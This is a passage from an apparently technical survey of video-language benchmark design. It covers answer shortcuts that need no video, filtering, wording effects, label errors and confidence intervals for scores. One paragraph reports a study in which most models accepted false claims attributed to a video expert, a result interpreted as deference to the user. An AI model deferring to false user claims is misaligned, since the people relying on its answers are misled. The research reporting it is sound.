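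An automatic version ranks the questions by how well a trained text-only model predicts their answers, removes the most predictable batch, retrains the model and repeats. Retraining matters because each removal changes which of the remaining answers are common. When the procedure ran within each question type and removed as many questions as the hand-written rules had, the gap was 14.1 to 14.7 points, compared with 12.2 to 12.4 for random removal. A lighter version, which only separated multiple-choice from numerical questions and removed a fifth of the benchmark, did no better than random removal.

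Pruning has several limits:

- It changes what the benchmark measures. The hand-written rules removed 85.7 percent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3 percent of the easy ones.
- It can create new patterns. If a builder deletes most of the counting questions whose answer is "2", a model can learn to avoid "2". Brown and colleagues did not rerun the stress test on the pruned set.
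- The choice of questions depends on the tool. Their language model and a simpler statistical method, each asked for the 200 most predictable questions, chose largely different ones.
- The benefit depends on the model being tested. For the untrained LLaVA-Video-7B, the gap grew by only half a point, probably because that model had not learned the patterns in the first place.

A benchmark with 5,130 questions can still be useful after half of them are deleted. Some GameplayQA categories have fewer than 100 questions, so changing the options or balancing the answers would be better than deleting many questions.

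### GameplayQA's filter and its ablation

Wang and colleagues deleted the questions that Gemini 3 Flash consistently answered correctly in three attempts without the video. They then ran an ablation, testing GPT-5 mini on the final benchmark with progressively less visual information.

| Input | All questions | Basic recognition | Time in one video | Several videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full video | 62.7% | 67.2% | 61.9% | 60.6% |
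| Frames in random order | 54.8% | 63.1% | 52.6% | 53.4% |
| One random frame | 41.7% | 52.9% | 40.9% | 33.7% |
| No video | 29.4% | 36.0% | 29.1% | 24.2% |

Wang and colleagues conclude from the 33.3-point drop without video that the benchmark requires visual grounding and can't be solved with language priors alone. GPT-5 mini clearly uses the video, and few benchmarks report an ablation this detailed. But the low score without video is weaker evidence about the questions than it seems, for three reasons.

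#### The filter lowers the score it is judged by

Removing every question that a model can answer without the video brings that model's blind score on the remaining questions close to zero, however poor those questions are. The effect is weaker for GPT-5 mini because a different model did the filtering, but the two probably make many of the same guesses, since both can use the fact that people hold rifles to reload them. The blind score before filtering would be a better measure of what the generator produces, but Wang and colleagues report only the score after filtering.

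Filtering out questions that a model answers correctly without the video also removes some good questions, because the model can guess right by luck. A model that guesses independently each time has a 1 in 64 chance of getting a four-option question right three times in a row, and a 1 in 8 chance for a yes/no question. If it repeats its first guess every time, as models often do, the chances rise to 1 in 4 and 1 in 2.

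Filtering could also unbalance the yes/no questions. If Gemini 3 Flash usually answers "no" when it can't see the clip, the filter would remove mainly questions whose right answer is no, and the remaining questions would favour a model that always says yes. Wang and colleagues report how often models accept false descriptions, so some of those descriptions did survive. Counting the questions whose right answer is yes and those whose right answer is no, before and after filtering, would show whether the balance shifted.

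#### Nobody can say what chance is

To calculate the share kept, a reader needs the chance level, and GameplayQA's paper doesn't give the number of yes/no questions. If the rest all have four options, then:

```
chance = 25% + 25% × (proportion of yes/no questions)
```

If none of the questions are yes/no, chance is 25 percent and the share kept is (29.4 − 25) / (62.7 − 25), or about 12 percent, similar to the Perception Test. If about 18 percent are yes/no, chance is 29.4 percent and the share kept is zero. If more than that are yes/no, GPT-5 mini did worse than guessing. Questions about which recording shows an action have video numbers as options, so they probably have only two or three choices, which would raise chance further.

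GPT-5 mini seems to have scored below chance on the questions about several videos. Its 24.2 percent is less than guessing would score even if every question had four options. One possible cause is the filter, which leaves questions whose most plausible answer is wrong. Another is that a model with no video may decline to choose. Wang and colleagues' scoring procedure has a separate code for replies with no clear choice, and these presumably count as wrong. The figures in parentheses for QBench-Video show how much such details can lower a blind score.

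#### Untrained models miss learnable patterns

Gemini 3 Flash had not been exposed to GameplayQA's answers, so the filter would keep questions that, like those in VSI-Bench, look hard to guess until one knows what the generator tends to produce. Such patterns could come from at least two sources. People edited many of the true labels, while Gemini 3 Pro drafted many of the false descriptions, and a trained model might learn to tell the two styles apart. Also, a description that is false in one question about a whole clip, such as "opens a crate", is false in every other question about that whole clip.

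The Test-set Stress-Test could measure both, but measuring the second requires care in assigning questions to folds. If questions about the same clip fall into different folds, the language model can memorise facts about that clip, such as that nobody opened a crate, which won't help it with new clips. A builder should therefore also run the test with all of a clip's questions in one fold. When Brown and colleagues similarly grouped VSI-Bench's questions by scene, the language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what it had learned applied to new scenes.

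#### How far one frame goes

The single-frame row of the ablation measures the fourth source of unearned marks, which no blind test can detect. One random frame recovers 12.3 of the 33.3 points that the video adds, or 37 percent. It recovers 26 percent for questions about several videos and 54 percent for basic recognition. A frame is enough for the basic questions about objects, but two-thirds of the basic questions are about actions and states. Reporting the single-frame score for each category would show how many of the "action" questions a model can answer from what is in the scene.

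### When the video contradicts the expected answer

Blind tests can't show whether a model that has the video still relies on the text, because the expected answer usually matches what the video shows, as when someone cuts vegetables before cooking them. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, rearranged cooking videos so that the two no longer matched, for example by putting serving before cooking. They asked which step came first, which came last and what the order was. They also asked the same kinds of question about black videos and unrelated ones, where the right response was that the video was blank or did not show the action.

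| | Rearranged video | Black video | Unrelated video | Errors that give the expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 94.9% | 100.0% | 96.1% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 9.3% | 72.4% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.5% | 56.8% | 27.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 16.0% | 14.9% | 19.2% | 69.7% |

Across the three conditions combined, all six models made errors that mostly followed the usual order of a recipe: 56 to 70 percent of each model's wrong answers were the one that order would suggest. A black video contains no visual evidence to override, so choosing the expected answer there shows only that the model guessed when it should have declined.

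The rearranged videos better test whether a model answers from its expectations instead of from what is visible. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the video on most of these questions, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B did so on few. Gemini's 9.3 percent on black videos is therefore weak evidence of how it answers when a video shows something. None of these models is current, so the effect sizes may differ in newer ones.

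Another REVEAL test resembles an existence question, but the prompt is written as if by a video expert who observed something. The task is to judge whether the expert's claim is true. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9 percent of the false claims, humans rejected 89.6 percent, and the other ten models all rejected fewer than half. Sethuraman and colleagues interpret the low rejection rates as deference to the user. The score covers only false claims, so it can't distinguish deference from some models' tendency to answer yes even without an expert in the prompt.

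To find where the information disappears, they trained simple classifiers on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's internal activations at each stage. For signals that the model's expectations overrode, the classifiers succeeded on the vision encoder's output but fell to chance by the language model's later layers. The direction of camera movement was barely detectable at any stage, with 39.3 percent accuracy at the encoder, where chance was 25 percent. Better training on how to use the video might help with the first kind of failure, but it can't recover a signal that the encoder never captured.

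### Questions whose text cannot help

Benchmark builders can also design questions so that the text alone doesn't help a model answer them. Brown and colleagues point to VQA v2, a 2017 image benchmark that pairs each question with two similar images that have different right answers. VIDHALLUC applies the same idea to video by asking the same yes/no questions about both clips in a similar pair.

Recordings of the same match are well suited to pairing one question with two videos that have different correct answers. Suppose a program asks "When the explosion occurred, which of these actions did the player perform?" once with one player's recording and once with a teammate's, where "the player" is the person whose view is shown. Both times the options are "climbs a ladder", "runs for cover", "opens a crate" and "reloads a rifle". The first player climbs a ladder, and the teammate runs for cover.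 A model that uses only the text, and answers the same text the same way, can get at most one of the two right. If credit requires both, it scores zero, however well it has learned the patterns in the generated questions. Random guessing would earn credit once in 16 tries on average.

This protects against the first three sources of unearned marks. It doesn't stop a model from picking "climbs a ladder" because a ladder is in view, so the distractors should include other things that each recording shows. This approach also needs stricter labels than a single question does, because exactly one option must be correct for each recording.

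Video-MME v2 uses a looser form of the same idea. It puts its 3,200 questions into 800 groups of four, and each group's score isn't proportional to the number of right answers. Piercy and colleagues calculated both scores for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

| Scoring | Chance | Blind | Full | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each question separately | 12.8% | 26.7% | 68.2% | 25.1% |
| By group | 3.5% | 10.2% | 51.5% | 14.0% |

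Group scoring cuts the share of its score that a model keeps without the video almost in half, without removing or rewriting any questions. This works because correct blind answers tend to be scattered across groups, while a model that watches the video can more often answer several questions in the same group correctly. Group scoring also makes the score with video harsher, since a model that understands a clip loses more than one question's share of the marks if it gets one question in the group wrong or if one label is wrong.

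## Repeated wording and limited linguistic variety

A model's score can depend on how a question is phrased even when the text contains no clues to the answer. GameplayQA asks about states with "Can you describe the POV player's state as: '...'?", and this wording raises three problems. First, a model might say yes when the blank is filled with "low health" but no to "Was the player's health low?", in which case the score holds for only one phrasing. Second, a model trained on thousands of questions in this form might learn to handle that wording and do worse on others. Third, hardly anyone would phrase the question this way, and someone watching the match would be more likely to ask "Is he nearly dead?"

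These complaints need different remedies. Rewriting the sentence ten ways could stop a model from relying on its exact words and still not produce a question that a viewer would ask. The complaint about training applies most to benchmarks such as AGQA, whose training and test questions come from the same 269 sentence patterns. Learning which answers are common is a separate problem, because a model can do that however varied the wording is.

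### What fixed wording makes possible

Using the same sentence for every question makes scores easier to interpret. If models do worse on "Did the player perform the action 'reloads a rifle'?" than on the same question about climbing a ladder, the words around the label can't be the reason. If every question had its own wording, the questions about reloading might have been harder to understand. Assigning wordings at random would balance these differences over thousands of questions, but not in a category of 29 questions.

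Repeated wording makes scores easier to compare only when the questions share a template. GameplayQA uses "performed" to ask about a player's actions and "describe" to ask about states, so a difference in scores between the two may come partly from the wording.

A template also requires every label to fit its slot. One of Wang and colleagues' templates begins "When the POV player's '...'", and another asks "was POV2 player's '...' at the same time?" The label "health is low" fits the first but not the second, which becomes "was POV2 player's 'health is low' at the same time?" "Health low" fits the second but not the first, and "low ammunition" fits neither. The counting template turns the label "a ladder" into "How many a ladder are there in the scene?"

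Capable models can probably understand most questions despite these grammatical errors, as people can. But if state labels make sentences ungrammatical more often than action labels do, some of the difference in scores between state and action questions comes from grammar rather than perception. Benchmark builders can avoid this by storing each label in several grammatical forms ("reloads", "reload", "reloading") and having each template specify which form it needs.

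### How far answers move with the wording

The share of answers that change when questions are reworded is a better measure of whether wording matters than accuracy is. Models A and B from the discussion of yes-bias had the same accuracy on 200 descriptions, but A answered yes 130 times and B 100 times. If rewording the questions made A behave like B, at least 30 of its answers would change but its accuracy would stay the same. Some models also vary from run to run, so a researcher should ask the identical question twice to see how many answers change without rewording.

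Small changes to an instruction can have large effects. In *Reinforcing Structured Chain-of-Thought for Video Understanding*, Peiyao Wang, Haotian Xu and colleagues (2026) tried several instructions that told a model to describe the video before answering. Accuracy was 26.95 percent when the instruction asked for the sequence of actions in a section marked "caption", and 16.12 percent when it asked for the sequence of events in a section marked "event". In the published examples, the model wrote a connected description after the first instruction and a list of short steps after the second. The wording therefore seems to have changed how the model approached the task, which is a different effect from misreading a reworded question.

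*TEMPCORE* (Ok and Lee, 2026) cites 2025 work by Jung and colleagues, which found that video models give inconsistent answers to equivalent questions about time.

Wording can also affect which frames a model receives. Ok and Lee tested eight open models with a program that chose frames by how well they matched the question's text. Adding the right answer to that text raised average accuracy across six benchmarks from 48.1 to 50.4 percent. They say the answer helped because question words such as "who" and "how many" match little in a picture, but the answer also gives the program the correct thing to look for. GameplayQA avoids this problem because it samples frames without using the question.

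### Measuring variety

A common measure is the type-token ratio, which divides the number of different words in a text (types) by the total number of words (tokens). Here it is for two sets of questions about the invented clip:

| Fixed template | Varied wording |
|---|---|
| Did the player perform the action "reloads a rifle"? | Did the player reload a rifle? |
| Did the player perform the action "climbs a ladder"? | Does the player climb a ladder at any point? |
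| Did the player perform the action "opens a crate"? | Is there a moment when the player opens a crate? |
| 12 types / 27 tokens = 0.44 | 18 types / 25 tokens = 0.72 |

The ratio depends heavily on how much text there is. If every new label in the fixed template brings two new words, the ratio for *n* questions is:

```
ratio = (6 + 2n) / 9n
```

The type-token ratio, which is the number of distinct words divided by the total number of words, falls from 0.44 for three questions to 0.23 for a hundred, though the template is no more repetitive. Real labels also reuse words, which lowers the ratio further.

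Ok and Lee report the ratio for six benchmarks, along with two other measures. Question-word entropy measures how evenly a benchmark mixes eleven kinds of question, such as "what" and "why". It is zero if all the questions are the same kind and about 3.46 if all eleven kinds are equally common. The vagueness score is the average of two ratings by language models, from 1 (clear) to 5.

| Benchmark | Questions | Words per question | Type-token ratio | Question-word entropy | Vagueness |
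|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 8,564 | 11.5 | 0.028 | 1.84 | 1.61 |
| MVBench | 4,000 | 13.1 | 0.038 | 2.04 | 1.63 |
| MLVU | 2,174 | 15.4 | 0.071 | 2.32 | 1.29 |
| LongVideoBench | 1,337 | 44.1 | 0.104 | 0.71 | 1.33 |
| EgoSchema | 500 | 24.5 | 0.114 | 1.24 | 2.71 |
| Video-MME | 2,700 | 13.6 | 0.151 | 2.27 | 1.47 |

NExT-QA has the lowest ratio even though people wrote its questions. But it has by far the most text, about 98,000 words compared with 12,000 in EgoSchema, so its low ratio is weak evidence of repetitive wording. MLVU and Video-MME are a fairer comparison, with roughly 33,000 and 37,000 words, and Video-MME uses more than twice as many different words as MLVU. Drawing samples of equal length from every benchmark would make all six comparable.

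LongVideoBench has a rich vocabulary but little variety in its kinds of question. Its questions describe clothes, rooms and positions in detail, and its ratio is nearly three times that of MVBench, which has a similar amount of text. But its entropy is 0.71, about what two kinds of question would give if one made up 80 percent of the total. Many different labels could also raise the ratio of a templated benchmark, so measuring the variety of its templates would require leaving out the contents of the slots.

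The vagueness scores suggest that most benchmark questions are clear, whether or not they come from templates. Clear questions are good for scoring but probably unlike everyday speech, in which people ask things like "What happened there?" None of the six benchmarks is fully templated in the way GameplayQA is, so the table gives no typical figures for fully templated benchmarks.

### Ways to add variety

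The simplest remedy for repeated wording is to write several interchangeable versions of each question. For VIDHALLUC, Li and colleagues wrote four versions of the yes/no question and four of the multiple-choice question, and assigned one at random to each item. Three of the yes/no versions ask whether something is the "prominent", "key" or "primary" action, and the fourth asks whether the video "primarily" features it. This keeps one odd word from affecting every item, but it adds little variety. Because each item gets only one version, researchers also can't tell whether a model would have answered that item differently if it were worded another way. They could find out by asking all four versions for a few hundred items.

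GameplayQA has an optional step in which a language model rewords the questions to make them sound more natural. Wang and colleagues report no test of how this rewording affects scores.

Peiyao Wang and colleagues rewrote their templates before filling them. Their dataset, EventFlowQA, has 50,000 training questions and 3,000 test questions about the order, timing and length of actions. They were training a model with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, and wanted to keep it from overfitting to simple, repetitive sentences. A language model wrote 10 to 15 versions of each of 15 templates, instructed to keep the time relation and the slots. For example, "What action happened immediately before ... in the video?" became "What activity took place directly prior to ... in the video?" The new wording keeps the meaning, but the finished question is still awkward because the label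 in the slot was "wipe screen again".

To test whether rewording the templates prevents overfitting, a benchmark builder could train a model on ten versions of each template and test it on the remaining versions. A lower score on the new versions, with the same clips and labels, would show that the model had partly learned the wording of the questions.

*CINEPILE* (2024), a set of about 305,000 questions on film clips, based its templates on about 30,000 human-written questions from three earlier datasets. GPT-3.5 replaced names with pronouns so that the clustering program would group questions by theme instead of by shared names. That left 17,575 different questions, which the program sorted into clusters. GPT-4 read ten questions from each cluster and wrote four templates for each. The dataset's builders then cut, merged and added to the roughly 300 results until they had 86 templates.

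Each of these loose templates is a theme, such as "Physical Possession", with a sample question. A language model writes the question and its options from a text description of the scene, so the wording can vary freely, but no program computes the answer from timed labels. The original questions were mostly about reasoning and understanding, so the builders had to add templates for perception by hand. Those original questions came from people writing for datasets, who may ask different things from people who want to know something about a video.

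Some questions people ask need new templates, because rewording the old ones would not produce them. People sometimes ask about things that never happened, whereas the reference in a GameplayQA question is always something that did. A program could replace that reference with a false description, as in "When the player opened a crate, which of these best describes their state?", and add the option "the player did not open a crate". Yoon and colleagues' results on false premises suggest that this would be a hard test. Vague questions are harder to generate because they often have several acceptable answers, which the generator is designed to avoid.

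### Paraphrases that change the answer

Rewording a question can make its answer key wrong. In the invented clip, the player climbs a ladder only after reloading, so the answer to "When the player was reloading, did they climb a ladder?" is no. A language model might reword this as "After reloading, did the player climb a ladder?", which reads well but changes the answer to yes.

Other paraphrasing errors are easier to miss. The reload is the only action immediately before the climb, but if a paraphrase drops "immediately", crouching also becomes a correct answer. If "the player" becomes "someone", the teammate's grenade throw becomes a correct answer too.

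Templates are much easier to check than finished questions. Fifteen templates with up to 15 versions each make at most 225 sentences, which one person can read in an afternoon. If a language model rewords each finished question separately, someone has to check every question.

A builder can also test the wording without the video. The idea is to give a person or a language model the written timeline of a clip along with the reworded question, and see whether the answer matches the key. Perception plays no part in this, so a mismatch points to the wording or to a misreading of it. The timeline has to be one on which different meanings lead to different answers. Two questions about the invented clip are enough to separate three time relations:

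| Wording | Did the player climb a ladder ...? | Did the player crouch ...? |
|---|---|---|
| before reloading | no | yes |
| while reloading | no | no |
| after reloading | yes | no |

If a paraphrase of "while" produces the answers in the last row, it now means "after". Questions about crouching alone would not have revealed the change.

### Tense and aspect in Perfect Times

Loginova and Ortega Loguinova (2025) deliberately vary the grammar of their templates in *Deep Temporal Reasoning in Video Language Models*. Their benchmark, Perfect Times, has 3,739 questions about 400 clips of everyday activities, in English, Italian, Russian and Japanese. Its twelve templates combine the order of two actions with aspect, which is whether a verb presents an action as completed ("opened the door") or ongoing ("was opening the door"). For example, the correct answer to "What had the person done before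 ...?" is a completed action, while the correct answer to "What had the person been doing before ...?" is an ongoing one.

The right answer has to match the question's verb form. Of the three distractors, one gives the right action in the wrong form, another gives a different action from the same clip, also in the wrong form, and the last has the right form but describes an action that isn't in the clip. The table shows how often six models chose each option in English.

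| Model | Correct | Right action, wrong form | Other action, wrong form | Action not in clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 43.4% | 22.2% | 30.4% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o | 43.3% | 22.0% | 31.1% | 3.6% |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 36.2% | 27.7% | 31.1% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 35.1% | 21.2% | 39.2% | 4.5% |
| InternVL2-8B | 34.9% | 27.3% | 29.1% | 8.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 33.4% | 25.4% | 31.0% | 10.2% |

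Humans averaged 93.4 percent across the four languages. The best result for any model was Gemini's 47.0 percent in Russian.

Much of this gap comes from grammar. Only two of the four options match the question's verb form, so a test-taker who noticed this could score 50 percent without the video, more than any model scored with it. In English, Gemini chose an option in the right form only 47 percent of the time, but when it did, it was correct 92 percent of the time, close to the human score. Loginova and Ortega Loguinova also conclude that models tend to ignore aspect. But "He was opening the door" is an understandable reply to "What did he do?", and a model that gives it may have perceived the action correctly.

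The results do give some evidence that the models have trouble with time. Both options in the wrong form describe actions from the clip, so grammar can't help a model choose between them. All six models chose the wrong action more often than the right one. Questions with "before" were also the hardest and those with "after" the easiest, perhaps because training data contain more questions about what happened next.

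The order of difficulty across languages differs between models and people. Gemini, GPT-4o and InternVL2 did best in Russian, where the verb itself often shows whether an action is complete. People scored lowest in Russian, at 83.8 percent, and highest in Japanese, at 98.4 percent. All six models date from early 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle aspect better.

Perfect Times also tests rewording directly, with some templates that differ only in the word that links the two actions. Models made significantly more errors with "when" than with "while", although the time relation and verb forms were the same. They also did worse with "when" than with "after". This may be partly because "when" is less precise. In Perfect Times it can mean that two actions overlapped, that one followed the other or that both ended together.

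GameplayQA's cross-reference questions mostly use "when" or "at the moment when" to mean that two labels overlap. Where the reference is an action, "while" would be clearer and wouldn't change the answer key. Asking those questions both ways would show how much of their difficulty comes from the choice of word.

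## Labelling errors and questions that share labels

A well-worded question can still have the wrong recorded answer, because the program copies a mistake in a label into every question that uses that label. In the invented clip, the player reloads a rifle from 2 to 5 seconds. Suppose the annotator had mistakenly marked the end at 7 seconds.

| Question | True end, 5 s | Wrong end, 7 s |
|---|---|---|
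| When the ladder appeared, did the player reload a rifle? | no | yes |
| When the player was reloading a rifle, did a ladder appear? | no | yes |
| During [00:05 to 00:07], did the player reload a rifle? | no | yes |
| During [00:05 to 00:07], which action did the player perform? crouches behind a wall; reloads a rifle; climbs a ladder; opens a crate | none of them | reloads a rifle |
| When did the player reload a rifle? | 00:02 to 00:05 | 00:02 to 00:07 |
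| Did the player reload a rifle? | yes | yes |

The program would also discard a valid question about what the player did when the ladder appeared if its options included both "climbs a ladder" and "reloads a rifle".

This mistake doesn't affect the answers to questions about the whole clip or about whether the reload came before the climb. A wrong description causes more errors. If the weapon was actually a pistol, even "Did the player reload a rifle?" has the wrong answer, and "When the player was reloading a rifle" refers to something that never happened.

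GameplayQA kept few of its candidate questions, which limits how many one labelling error can spoil. Even if each of the 2,365 final questions used five descriptions (four options and a reference), the average description would appear in fewer than three questions. But sampling doesn't lower the share of faulty questions, because it drops sound and faulty ones alike.

The share of questions with a wrong label can be larger than the share of labels that are wrong, because each question uses several labels. If 2 percent of descriptions were wrong and every question used four, about 8 percent of questions would contain at least one wrong description. Some of those questions would still be valid, because a distractor with slightly wrong times is often still false. A builder who records which labels each question uses can check the most frequently used labels first.

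### Would perfect labels give perfect questions?

Even when the templates and rules are right, labels that are each accurate can together produce a bad question, contrary to Wang and colleagues' claim that perfect labels would give perfect questions. Suppose a clip has the labels "crouches behind a wall" at 0 to 2 seconds and "ducks behind cover" at 5 to 6 seconds. The program treats these as different actions, so it can use the second as a temporal distractor in a question about the first two seconds. Both options are then correct.

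Events without labels cause the same trouble. No annotator can supply a label for every true description of every moment, so finished questions need their own check, however good the labels are.

Wang and colleagues' own inspection supports this. They attribute the faulty questions partly to misplaced start and end times, which better labels would fix, and partly to options that were too similar, which better labels might not fix. Elsewhere, when discussing questions that ask why a player did something, they describe the same faults as ambiguous answers. GameplayQA has 148 such questions, and two motives can both be defensible however carefully the action is labelled.

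### How many questions are faulty

Published error rates for video benchmarks count different things, so they don't rank the benchmarks by quality.

| Benchmark | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GameplayQA | faulty questions in a sample of 120 | 8% |
| LVBench | answers whose text changed after relabelling | 20.5% |
| LVBench | answers that moved to another existing option | 6.1% |
| VideoOdyssey, visual questions | answers corrected during quality control | 1.7% |
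| VideoOdyssey, audio-visual questions | answers corrected during quality control | 3.5% |
| TraceAV-Bench | questions rejected from a sample of 330 | 1.2% |

The figures for *VideoOdyssey* (2026), a benchmark of videos at least an hour long, cover errors that its builders caught and fixed. *TraceAV-Bench* (2026), which also uses long videos with sound, replaced the questions its auditors rejected. The paper adds that auditing a sample measures the remaining error but doesn't certify every question.

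GameplayQA's 8 percent rate of faulty questions is uncertain because it comes from about ten faults in a sample of 120. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 15 percent, or roughly 110 to 350 questions in the full benchmark. Wang and colleagues also spread the sample evenly over the question types, so the overall rate could differ if the larger types have a higher or lower rate of faults than average.

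Human-written questions can also have bad answer keys, as in LVBench, a set of questions about long videos. Piercy and colleagues had 34 annotators from an outside company answer all 1,549 questions again. Annotators saw the recorded answer only after writing their own and noting where in the video the evidence was. The team excluded 19 questions as unanswerable, and the relabelling changed the answer text for 313 of the other 1,530.

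The 20.5 percent probably overstates how often LVBench marked the wrong option as right. In 219 of the 313 cases, the new answer was an option that the annotators had reworded. If all 313 original answers had been wrong, a model that always chose the right option would have scored 79.5 percent, yet Gemini 3.6 Flash had scored 84.1 percent. Many of the rewordings must therefore have left the right option in the same position, unless the model made many of the same mistakes as the answer key. The 94 answers that changed to a different original option are clearer errors.

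A program could have caught some of LVBench's other faults. For example, one question lists "RACE TO RESCUE" twice among its options, but only one of the two is marked correct.

### The highest reachable score

Faulty questions put a ceiling on the score of even a perfect viewer. If *e* is the share of faulty questions and *h* is how often the perfect viewer happens to get credit for one, then:

```
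highest expected score = 1 − e × (1 − h)
```

With 8 percent of questions faulty, a viewer who answers every sound question correctly and gets a quarter of the faulty ones right by luck would score 94 percent. If every faulty question has two right options and the viewer picks the accepted one half the time, the score would be 96 percent.

Faulty questions hardly matter for a model that scores 67 percent, because most of its errors must be real mistakes. But a model that answered 95 percent of the sound questions correctly would score about 89 percent, and more than half of its apparent errors would come from faulty questions, which would mislead anyone studying those errors to improve the model.

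Random faults would barely affect comparisons between models, shrinking a true gap of 5 points to 4.6. Faults that favour one model are more worrying. Gemini 3 Pro drafted GameplayQA's labels, so any mistake that annotators missed would become a recorded answer, and another Gemini model might repeat the mistake and be marked correct. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads GPT-5 by 4.3 points. Faulty keys seem unlikely to explain the whole lead, because Gemini 2.5 Pro would have to match them about 54 percentage points more often than GPT-5 does, but they could explain part of it.

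Correcting the answer keys on LVBench reversed the order of two systems. With the original keys, Gemini 3.6 Flash led Gaia, one of the three agents that Piercy and colleagues tested, by 84.1 to 82.2 percent on the answerable questions. With the corrected keys, Gaia led by 86.3 to 84.9 percent. Piercy and colleagues present the reversal as evidence about the keys and not about which system is better, which is sensible because both gaps are small.

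### Why questions about one video are not independent

GameplayQA has about 24 questions per video. If the footage is dark, or the sampled frames miss a reload, a model may fail several of them for the same reason. The 24 answers then contain less information than 24 answers that are each about a different video.

The usual correction is the design effect, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies to test prompts built from shared templates. If *m* is the average number of questions per group and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two questions in the same group:

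```
design effect         = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ
effective sample size = number of questions / design effect
```

Wang and colleagues don't report *ρ*, so the table shows the standard error and margin for a score of 67 percent at different values of *ρ*. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar videos and questions would give. The margin is the half-width of a 95 percent confidence interval.

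| Assumed correlation | Design effect | Effective questions | Standard error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2,365 | 0.97 points | ±1.9 |
| 0.05 | 2.1 | 1,109 | 1.41 points | ±2.8 |
| 0.10 | 3.3 | 724 | 1.75 points | ±3.4 |
| 0.20 | 5.5 | 428 | 2.27 points | ±4.5 |

A correlation of 0.1 is a reasonable guess. *Prediction or Persistence?* (2026), a study of how well models predict what comes next in a video, used 27,000 trials from 704 videos. Allowing for shared videos made its intervals up to 2.12 times as wide, which implies a correlation of up to about 0.09. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that standard errors on three text benchmarks grew by factors of 1.1 to 3.05, which implies correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.5.

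Grouping matters much less when each video has few questions. *Accuracy and Cost Claims Do Not Survive Re-Execution in Agentic VideoQA* (2026) analysed 1,283 questions about 922 videos (1.39 per video), and allowing for shared videos barely changed the intervals. A builder limited to 2,365 questions would therefore learn more from 1,000 videos than from 100, though labelling the extra videos would take far more work.

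Questions can also resemble each other across videos. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 115 video benchmarks in *Video-Index* and used the similarity of wording and footage to measure how varied the questions were. A sample of 200 questions typically had the variety of 32 completely different ones. That 32 is not an effective sample size in the sense used above, because a model can answer one of two similar questions correctly and the other incorrectly. But repetition affects scores. When Song and colleagues gave less weight to near-duplicates, accuracy changed by more than 1 percent on 93 benchmarks.

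### Resampling whole videos

Researchers can avoid guessing the correlation if they have the result for each question. The method, called a cluster bootstrap, works like this for GameplayQA:

1. Draw 100 videos at random from the 100, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the questions about each drawn video, and take them twice if the video came up twice.
3. Calculate the score.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The range that contains the middle 95 percent of the scores is the confidence interval.

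*RAVEN-Bench* (2026) uses this procedure for its 100 pairs of aerial videos, which have twelve questions per pair. Drawing single questions instead would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow.

In GameplayQA, 513 questions are about several recordings of the same match. Those recordings should stay together, so the unit to draw is the match where there is one and the video otherwise. This gives fewer, larger groups and probably wider intervals.

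Miller also gives a formula that needs no resampling. With the scores coded as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, it amounts to:

```
standard error = √( sum over videos of D² ) / number of questions
D = sum of (score − average score) over one video's questions
```

*D* is large if a model tends to get a video's questions all right or all wrong, because the differences within that video add up. If the model gets some right and some wrong, the differences mostly cancel.

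### Comparing two models on the same questions

A benchmark may be able to separate two models even when their individual scores have wide intervals. With a correlation of 0.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 71.3 percent and GPT-5's 67.0 percent each have a margin of error of more than 3 points. If the two models had taken separate tests, the margin on their 4.3-point difference would be about 4.8 points, so the lead could be due to chance.

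But Gemini and GPT-5 answered the same questions, and a hard video is usually hard for both. A paired comparison uses the difference on each question, which is 1 if only Gemini is right, −1 if only GPT-5 is right, and 0 otherwise. If exactly one model is right on a quarter of the questions, the margin of error on the lead is about 2.0 points, before any allowance for questions that share a video. The 4.3-point lead is then unlikely to be luck.

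The adjustment for shared videos is usually smaller when comparing two models, because subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels much of what questions about the same video have in common. It can still matter if, for example, one model is unusually good at *Minecraft*. Resampling whole videos and recalculating the difference each time accounts for this. The software library *evalci* (2026) supports paired and clustered comparisons of this kind.

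Small differences between models remain hard to detect. By Miller's sample-size formula, a test needs about 2,200 independent questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two models that disagree on a quarter of the questions. GameplayQA has barely that many questions, even before correcting for questions that share a video. Gemini 3 Flash's 1.2-point lead over GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that Gemini is better.

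### Small categories and the human score

The uncertainty is much greater within categories. GPT-5 correctly answered 14 of the 29 questions on counting static objects (48.3 percent). Even ignoring shared videos, the 95 percent interval runs from about 31 to 66 percent, which includes the scores of eleven of the other fifteen models. With fifteen categories and sixteen models, some of the highest scores in the small categories are bound to be partly luck.

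The human score of 80.5 percent needs similar caution. Wang and colleagues don't say how many people took part or how many questions they answered. The score may come from the sample of 120 questions used to look for faulty ones, but it can't be the result of answering all 120 once each, since 96 right would be 80.0 percent and 97 would be 80.8. The category scores suggest a total near 120. They fit 16 right out of 19 for references within one video, 10 out of 13 for locating times and 4 out of 7 for motives, and all fifteen categories together can fit 95 right out of 118.

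With 118 questions, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the human score could plausibly be anywhere from 73 to 88 percent. People scored 9.2 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but given the uncertainty in both scores, the gap could be as small as 1 point or as large as 17. If only one or two people answered, the human score also depends on how well they know the games. If they were the annotators, they may have remembered the clips.

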